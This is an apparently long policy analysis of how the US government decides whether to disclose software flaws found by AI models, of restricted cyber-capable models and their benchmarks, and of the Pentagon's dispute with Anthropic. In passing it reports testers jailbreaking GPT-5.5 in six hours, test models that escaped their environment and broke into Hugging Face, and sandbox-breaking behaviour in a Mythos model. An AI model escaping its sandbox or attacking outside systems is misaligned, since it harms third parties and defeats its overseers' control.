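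This exemption covers some of the flaws with the strongest case for patching. As Zero Day points out, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. An agency that buys on those terms knows that others have the flaw or soon will, and reviewers would normally treat that as a reason to disclose it.

Some people in the trade want purchased flaws to have more protection from disclosure. CyberSecPolitics (2020), a blog on cyber policy, argues that the government should assure suppliers that its default will be not to disclose anything it buys, and should consult them about the technical risks. Suppliers have a financial reason to want this, since disclosure ends their instalments. A researcher who expects disclosure may also sell to a different government. The argument is strongest for exclusive purchases, where the agency is the only customer.

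Officials defend the practice of keeping some flaws secret more readily than they defend particular exemptions. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, argued that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). He considered it a vital federal responsibility to weigh the risks and benefits.

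Reformers had asked the government to review every flaw individually, publish regular reports and disclose everything after a short time. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who had worked for intelligence agencies before founding security consultancies, called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea", according to Fortune. Lawfare objected that if an agency gives up a useful flaw and no patch follows, it has lost the intelligence and made nobody safer.

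By that reasoning, anyone judging the VEP needs to know how many disclosed flaws the vendors patched. Congress asked for that number, and ODNI replied that the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

Congress has put little of the process into law. The PATCH Act, introduced in 2017, would have created a review board by statute, chaired by the secretary of homeland security, but it did not pass. The provision Congress did enact, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, requires reports about the VEP but leaves the review itself to the president. Each year the director of national intelligence must tell the intelligence committees how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded. An intelligence agency must also tell the committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit.

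That report is classified, apart from an appendix that ODNI must publish. Zero Day found that the requirement dates from 2018 but that ODNI had released only the 2023 appendix, after Senator Ron Wyden obtained it. An aide to Wyden complained that the public still cannot see how often the spying agencies outvote the defensive ones. Kenway and Garcia's *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021) had already concluded that the process lacked sufficient accountability, transparency and public trust. *Vulnerabilities Equities Process and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says that anyone without a security clearance has to rely on the word of the people involved.

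Because the review rests on policy, each administration can change its direction. The charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent official, director of the VEP, but *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* notes that the administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. Healey told Zero Day that a president who wants more hacking could easily reverse the default, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless someone gives a reason to disclose it.

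### Britain's review, and China, Russia and Iran

On the day the American charter appeared, *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) called on other governments to consider how they decide whether to reveal flaws. GCHQ published its own process a year later, in November 2018, and Australia's signals intelligence agency published one in 2019.

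GCHQ also presumes that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the British intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, looks at each flaw first. If they cannot agree to disclose it, the case goes to an Equity Board chaired by a senior official, usually from the Centre. The Centre's chief executive leads a committee that oversees the procedure and can take hard cases to GCHQ's director or the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews withheld flaws at least once a year.

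Britain keeps the decision largely inside one intelligence agency, GCHQ, though people from its defensive arm hold the main positions. Other departments join the board when a case calls for them, while the American departments have permanent seats. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides outside oversight that the VEP lacks. The exemptions also differ. GCHQ does not review flaws that a partner has already considered and shared, or flaws in products that their makers no longer support. There may be no one to patch an unsupported product, which was the concern raised in Lawfare.

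China, Russia and Iran have not published an equities review. Defenders of the American process often say that these countries have nothing like it, but the lack of a published review is weak evidence for that, since the United States had its own review for four years before admitting it.

China probably does weigh a flaw's uses before the flaw becomes public. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, with its American counterpart. The Chinese database was usually faster, but it was slow to publish some serious flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were exploiting. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably checking flaws for their value in espionage before publishing them. Since 2021, the two-day reporting rule has given the Chinese state early knowledge of many more flaws.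 China appears to lack a published commitment to disclose flaws and a vote for agencies whose only job is defence. There is too little public evidence to say how Russia or Iran decides.

### A flaw found with a withheld model

Suppose an NSA team has hosted access to a withheld model and uses it to examine the software in a popular firewall that protects both American hospitals and a foreign ministry. The model finds a flaw that lets an outsider take control of the firewall, and the team confirms it. This case is hypothetical, but the US government already knows that such models can find flaws in its own software. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June, in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*, that tests with Mythos had exposed flaws in classified systems.

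The firewall flaw is new and its vendor doesn't know about it, so the NSA should submit it for review. But the developer's servers processed both the request and the answer. If the developer keeps that traffic and its staff notice the flaw, they might report it to the vendor. The flaw would then count as publicly known under the charter, and the review would end. An agency that wants to keep its findings secret therefore has a reason to ask for a copy of the model on its own machines, or for a contract that bars the developer from looking at its traffic.

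Such a contract could also keep the flaw out of the VEP. If it treats everything the model finds as confidential, the NSA's lawyers could argue that it restricts disclosure, so paragraph 5.4 applies. The argument would be weak if the NSA had asked for the confidentiality clause or the developer were willing to waive it. But the NSA judges first whether its own exemption applies, and the public would see neither the contract nor the reasoning.

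Suppose instead that a contractor runs the same model, finds the same flaw and sells it to the NSA and two other customers under a non-disclosure agreement. The flaw is now exempt, although more people have it. It could also be exempt if GCHQ ran the model and passed the flaw to the NSA under an existing memorandum.

If the NSA does submit the flaw, it recommends withholding it so that it can be used against the foreign ministry. The Department of Homeland Security objects because the hospitals would remain exposed. Much of the argument between their experts would concern rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. Before 2026, the NSA could have cited Ablon and Bogart's estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of stockpiled flaws within a year. Homeland Security can now reply that every other customer approved for the model could use it to search the same firewall.

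The experts could test this by running the model on the firewall's code 20 times, with ordinary instructions, and counting how often it finds the flaw. They could never test a flaw found by a person this way. If the model found the flaw in 15 of the runs, it would be a poor one to keep secret. If the model never found it, the NSA could more plausibly say that its own expertise had led to the discovery, though a better model might still find the flaw next month.

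When the board votes to withhold a flaw, it reviews the flaw again after a year, or sooner if an agency catches someone exploiting it. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of rediscovery, other people would find about 6 percent of withheld flaws before that first annual review, and 44 percent if the rate were ten times as high.

The number of flaws is a harder problem. OpenAI's agents confirmed 1,724 Linux flaws in 30 hours, 44 times as many as the VEP disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. If one expert from each of the board's ten members spent an hour on each flaw, the review would take 17,240 hours, or between eight and nine years of full-time work for one person. Most of the flaws would get no real examination before a five-day deadline for objections.

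An agency could respond by submitting less. The charter requires it to submit a flaw as soon as practicable but sets no deadline in days, so a backlog could build up before the secretariat's time limits begin. The agency could also leave its model's findings unconfirmed and argue that a suspected flaw is not yet a vulnerability. OpenAI's agents listed 584 suspected flaws that they did not confirm. The VEP reviews flaws an agency already has, so it would have little to review if the agency used its model to find flaws only when operations needed them.

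### Flaws that the developer finds

If the developer's staff find the firewall flaw, the VEP never starts. The board reviews flaws that federal agencies discover or receive from government contractors and foreign partners. The VEP doesn't require a private company working on its own account to submit anything, so the company can tell the vendor, wait, or keep the flaw to itself.

Most of the flaws known to have come from withheld models fall into this group. By 1 September 2026, the partners and staff of Anthropic's Project Glasswing had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects, according to that week's issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. That is 59 times the VEP's total for fiscal 2023. The comparison is loose because an intelligence agency looks for different flaws, but it gives an idea of how many disclosure decisions are now made outside government.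 Anthropic also knew that at least 421 of the flaws had patches, while ODNI could not supply a comparable figure.

A developer's discovery can still enter the VEP if the developer tells an agency before it tells the vendor. The agency then holds an unpatched flaw and should submit it, unless the developer shared it under a non-disclosure agreement. The same should apply when CAISI finds a flaw while testing a model, since its parent department, Commerce, has a seat on the board. The charter leaves out flaws that government researchers intend to disclose quickly, so an agency that passes a developer's report to the vendor needs no vote. In 2026 the government began setting up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as a voluntary channel for companies.

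### Proposals to change the process

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to measure how well AI models find and exploit flaws. The 13 June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) pointed out that the order does not specify how to report those flaws to the people who can fix them.

Section 710 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require the NSA's director to evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is sufficient for "identifying AI vulnerabilities" and report back, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That phrase most naturally means flaws in AI systems, such as a way past a model's safeguards. The section's heading in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also refers to "artificial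 intelligence security vulnerabilities". An evaluation limited to those would miss the many ordinary software flaws that AI finds. The bill would also have the NSA assess a process for which it runs the secretariat and in which it has much to lose.

ExecutiveGov reported that the House committee's version would spend more on giving intelligence agencies access to frontier models for collection and cyber operations. If both measures became law, agencies could find many more flaws before anyone finished studying how to review them.

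Daniel and Healey, who both know the VEP well, argued in September in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will find so many flaws that a different process is needed for deciding which ones to keep. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an updated VEP, and for standard disclosures from AI developers about what their models can do. Those disclosures would help the board, which can't estimate rediscovery without knowing what other people's models can find. A paper featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a tension between offence and defence that grows as both the United States and China gain such models, and recommends national and international coordination that includes vendors and infrastructure operators.

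Some older proposals would suit the new conditions without requiring a new institution. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists calls to retain flaws for less time, reassess them more often and give the private sector seats on the board. Monthly reassessment would suit flaws that many models can find, but it would multiply the board's work by twelve, so it would be practical only if far fewer flaws needed a full hearing.

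The board could achieve that by making disclosure automatic for any flaw that a commercially available model finds in repeated tests, and hearing arguments only about the rest. An agency would lose little by disclosing a flaw that others were about to find. The rule would not cover exempt purchases unless the government also narrowed paragraph 5.4, and a developer's own discoveries would remain outside the process.

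## What holding a model back achieves, and for how long

While a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, its approved customers can use the model to look for flaws that others would need more time and skill to find. The UK AI Security Institute describes such a head start as preparation time for defenders. It ends when another developer sells a comparable model or publishes the weights of one. An intelligence agency that wants to exploit these flaws before vendors patch them has the same few months to do so.

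### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first made Mythos Preview available to defenders through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many of them had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. IBM joined the programme in May.

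Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own software and open-source software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for running the model and said it would give another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

The choice of partners left gaps. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observed that makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, seemed to be missing. Outsiders also couldn't tell how much of the credit would reach the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

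On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. The programme then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand expected to need them.

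### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI instead sold its general models to everyone, with filters against hacking that it relaxed for people it had vetted. By April 2026 it was extending this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access and illustrates them with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that demonstrates the flaw and offers safer help. The version for vetted defenders writes the code but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group doing authorised break-in tests, writes the code and runs it against the site.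 Customers at the higher levels must use phishing-resistant logins.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The company was therefore withholding permission to use an ability that the public model already had. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI also began letting approved security companies build the vetted version of GPT-5.5 into products for their own customers. This brings the model to many more defenders, but OpenAI relies on those companies to know who is using it.

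### One model sold in two versions

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June, when it released one model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, although the testers did not try to evade the classifiers.

Since then Anthropic has widened access to the vetted version every month or two. In August it opened Mythos 5 to more corporate security teams, on condition that people review the results (Mboizi, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*, 2026). The 5.1 versions followed in September with the same split. On 6 October the company replaced its separate access schemes with a single three-tier scheme (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

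The lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply for it. Only organisations can get the tier for simulated attacks, and a third covers specialised work. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, adds that higher tiers have fewer blocked requests and stricter identity checks, and that every participant must let Anthropic retain its data. The data retention requirement would trouble an intelligence agency more than a bank.

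The public version has also become less restrictive. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 percent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

### What the tests measured

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April 2026.

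Some reports give 68.6 percent for the same model, a score from the institute's 30 April comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the gap is within the margin of error. The drop from 73 to 68.6 percent is probably due to chance or a change in the exercises. Chance can affect the score because the institute averages a few attempts at each exercise and has few hard ones. A version of the set it used in July had only eight at expert level. Comparisons with GPT-5.5 should use 68.6 percent, since both scores come from the same report.

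To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than a single exercise, the institute built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

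In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that findings about one version of a model may not hold for later versions. A developer can therefore hold a model considerably stronger than the one it first announced.

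Both simulations were easier than a real attack because nobody defended the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network once it was inside.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives scores of 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. On another academic test, with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. Mythos Preview therefore had a much clearer lead in writing exploits than in the institute's exercises, and writing exploits matters more to a spy agency.

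### Whether defenders used the time

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, also studied what Glasswing did for its partners. The study uses public records of 177,104 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. It mainly compares 13 organisations (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not use Anthropic's models at any point. The comparison covers the six months before and after the launch.

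Mosk assumed that without Glasswing both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate, and attributed the difference to Mythos Preview. The data give the assumption some support. The groups' disclosures had not diverged in the months before the partners got the model, and a placebo test that set the launch date a year earlier found no effect.

The partners' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of the Chinese firms. The average partner had disclosed 29 flaws a month and now disclosed about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws increased the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws credited to a partner's own staff rose from about four a month to 32. Vendors fixed the flaws that outsiders reported as quickly as before, though the partners had not yet disclosed many of their own findings.

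A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, gives a smaller and less certain increase of about 40 percent. It ends in May, and some of those firms may have gained access after that. The 26 firms could use GPT-5.5 and other American models, while the Chinese firms had weaker domestic ones. The 120 percent figure therefore overstates what Mythos Preview adds for a company that can already buy the best public alternative.

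Part of the increase came from people who didn't have the model. Outside researchers' reports to the partners roughly tripled, and most came from newcomers with no credited flaws in 2024. If many newcomers had begun searching famous American products with public AI models, the partners' disclosures would have risen even without Glasswing. Established researchers who had specialised in the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, so some of the benefit may have reached firms without access.

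Mosk found no change in the number of flaws already under attack when they became public. Their share of the partners' disclosures fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms and about 60 percent relative to the large firms elsewhere, but because the number did not change, the result on attacks is weaker than it first appears.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers are already exploiting can fall even if nobody prevents an attack. Before the launch, the 13 partners disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers were already exploiting about four of them, or 1.1 percent. With about 470 more disclosures a month, the same four make up 0.5 percent, less than half the earlier share.

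Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The numbers are small. Within three months of disclosure, attackers had exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws, compared with 59 of the partners'. A real effect might also take longer to appear, because most of the exploits attackers had used by September probably predated the launch.

The study counts published flaws, so it can't show how many remain or whether customers installed the patches. It would also miss an exploit that an intelligence agency used without anyone noticing. It gives good evidence that defenders with early access found and fixed more flaws, but little evidence yet that states or criminals lost any flaws they were using.

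### How long the lead lasted

In April Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

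GPT-5.5 was on general sale, protected by its filters. The institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. An ability close to that of Mythos Preview was available within weeks to anyone who could find such a jailbreak.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, pose a more lasting problem. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

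If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. IAPS had forecast in the spring that Chinese models would reach that level by November or sooner. The institute was more careful, noting that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would repeat April's unusually large jump.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that jump. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July and promised to release its weights by the 27th. A week after the announcement, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten.

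K3 did worse at writing exploits. The Decoder reported that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The most serious result is running arbitrary code, which K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the best closed models achieved on 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the scores compare raw ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

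| Model | Announced or released in 2026 | Full 32-step attacks in 10 attempts | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, restricted | 3 (first version), 6 (newer version) | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April, on sale with filters | 2 in April, 3 in May | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June, open weights | stalled after about step 11 | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, open weights promised | 1 | 32% |

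The ExploitBench scores allow only rough comparisons. Woodward and Rogoyski give 24 percent for the best open-weight model before K3, while Mosk gives 21.4 percent for what is probably the same model.

A little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, K3, a model meant for free download, could occasionally do what no model had done before April, though it was still well behind Mythos Preview at writing difficult exploits. Other developers were following closely. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, noted that Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview within days of K3, though without benchmark results. By then, a researcher had used K3 to find new flaws in real software.

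The best American models improved too, and by July they were well ahead of the original Mythos Preview. A developer that keeps restricting its newest model can therefore stay some months ahead of open-weight models, but it can't keep any particular level of ability scarce for long.

### Whether withholding is marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises the product's power. Woodward and Rogoyski link such warnings to developers' need to raise enormous sums for training. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 went on sale just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The Decoder raised another theory, that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

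Anthropic was short of computers when it launched Fable 5, and it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once the company had enough. But the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic vets customers for Mythos 5, which is the same model at the same price.

Two governments' institutes have also tested the model, so the claim that it is unusually capable no longer depends on Anthropic's word. The figures on what partners found deserve more suspicion, because Anthropic had not released the raw data behind its May update, as Aspen Digital pointed out, and Mosk's public records confirm only the findings that partners disclosed.

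The commercial explanation is strongest for the weeks after GPT-5.5's release, when OpenAI was selling a model that performed about as well in the institute's tests and Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to a small group. Either Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI was not cautious enough, and a jailbreak that took six hours to develop suggests the latter. Anthropic may well have had both commercial and safety motives, but a government that wants the model has little reason to care which was stronger.

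### Who is less safe without access

Mosk compares Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control set by a private company. The excluded firms did not disclose fewer flaws after the launch than before, so they fell behind the partners without clearly becoming less safe. They would become less safe if attackers obtained a model of this class while the firms' own engineers could not.

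Everyone who uses the partners' products benefits from the patches, including people in Shanghai. Excluded vendors' products get less help, and some are used abroad. The exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers assemble into large networks of infected devices.

American allies have a different complaint, because they had access and lost it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the US order of June 2026 showed how quickly a foreign government can remove a tool that defenders rely on. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. They also concede that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins, so the danger to these countries lies more in the coming years.

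Safeguards can hinder defenders even when they can buy access to the models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for help. According to Aspen Digital, it ran another model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. Vetting programmes are meant to prevent such refusals, but only for organisations that join before they need help.

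### The software around the model

A model needs other software, often called a harness, to run code, read files, keep notes and divide up a long task. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that offensive capability belongs to the whole system and that restricting the model is necessary but not enough. They cite a benchmark on which the same model's success rate ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness. In their own experiment, a very small model reliably found planted flaws when it had hand-built components around it, but found few or none without them.

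Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos, a security researcher, used a harness with older public Claude models to reproduce findings like those of Mythos Preview. Reproducing a result may be easier than finding it first, because the researcher knows there is something to find. Still, his work suggests that a skilled team can make up part of the difference between a public model and a withheld one.

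The model matters as well as the harness. The AI Security Institute used a deliberately simple harness in its timed exercises, and the newest models still improved faster than its earlier trend had predicted. A good harness also improves a strong model, so withholding a model does most to slow attackers who lack the skill to build a good harness, and less to slow a state agency with its own engineers. Anthropic has also treated its tools as sensitive. In June it offered those it had built for Glasswing only on request, to security teams it trusted.

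### Why a short lead makes early access valuable

If a spy agency had received Mythos Preview in March 2026, when Glasswing's partners were starting to use it, the agency could have searched a foreign ministry's software for flaws while few others were looking. By October, hundreds of organisations had searched the most important programs with the same model or a better one, and had reported many of the flaws an agency would have wanted to keep secret.

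The agency could instead wait a few months for a comparable open-weight model, which it could run privately without asking permission. By then its rivals would have the same model, and defenders would have had time to patch. Waiting suits an agency whose targets neglect their updates, but one attacking a well-run network could lose most of its advantage.

Even a few weeks matter when the lead is this short. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily share their most capable models with the US government for up to 30 days before release. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after release, the full 30 days would lengthen the government's lead by 14 to 25 percent. A defensive agency can also use the time to repair government networks before the model reaches more people.

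Computing power may extend the advantage. IAPS cites AI Security Institute tests in which a tenfold increase in computing power improved performance on simulated attacks by up to 59 percent. A state with large data centres could therefore get more from a model than most other customers, even after the model became widely available.

No single model would satisfy an agency for long. Anthropic announced four generations of Mythos between April and November 2026, and a copy of the first would have been well behind by July. An agency that wants to stay ahead needs an arrangement with the developer that covers each new model before its release.

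## How a state can make a lab give it access

A developer may be willing to supply a government with each new model as long as the two agree on how the government may use it. If they disagree, the government can use its buying power or a law that compels companies to help. The government may want ordinary use of the model, a version with weaker safeguards, a copy of the weights, or the labour of the developer's staff.

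Legislators wrote most of these laws so that states could obtain goods in wartime or the messages of a particular suspect. Few clearly cover a demand to use a model for hacking.

### Contracts and exclusion from government work

Any agency with a budget can negotiate for access. When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it normally gets the same licence terms as other customers. It gets broad rights only to software whose development it paid for. Leading AI developers have trained their models mostly with private money, so the Pentagon gets the weights only if the developer agrees. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the later dispute with Anthropic showed that the Pentagon's strategy contradicted itself.

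A company can publicly refuse the terms and lose the sale. The government can also exclude the company as a "supply chain risk", which stops other contractors from using its products in the work the exclusion covers. The Pentagon has this power under a procurement law known as section 3252 and under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Exclusion doesn't give the government access, so it can pressure a company only while it is still a threat. In 2026 the Pentagon carried out the threat against Anthropic under both laws.

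### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

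Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than over its commercial service. Once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see requests, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

By January 2026 that policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The dispute was over its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to fire. The Pentagon did not need to win that dispute to use Claude for hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the Pentagon excluded the company.

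In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March.

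In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon's relations with Anthropic also suffered when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

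### From the ultimatum to the courts

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

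Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. It sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under FASCSA must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no basis to believe that Anthropic would do so. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped this argument and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

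Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

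FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and might restrict uses the Pentagon wants. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not change the result, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train them. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

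Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not an openly stated contract restriction. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

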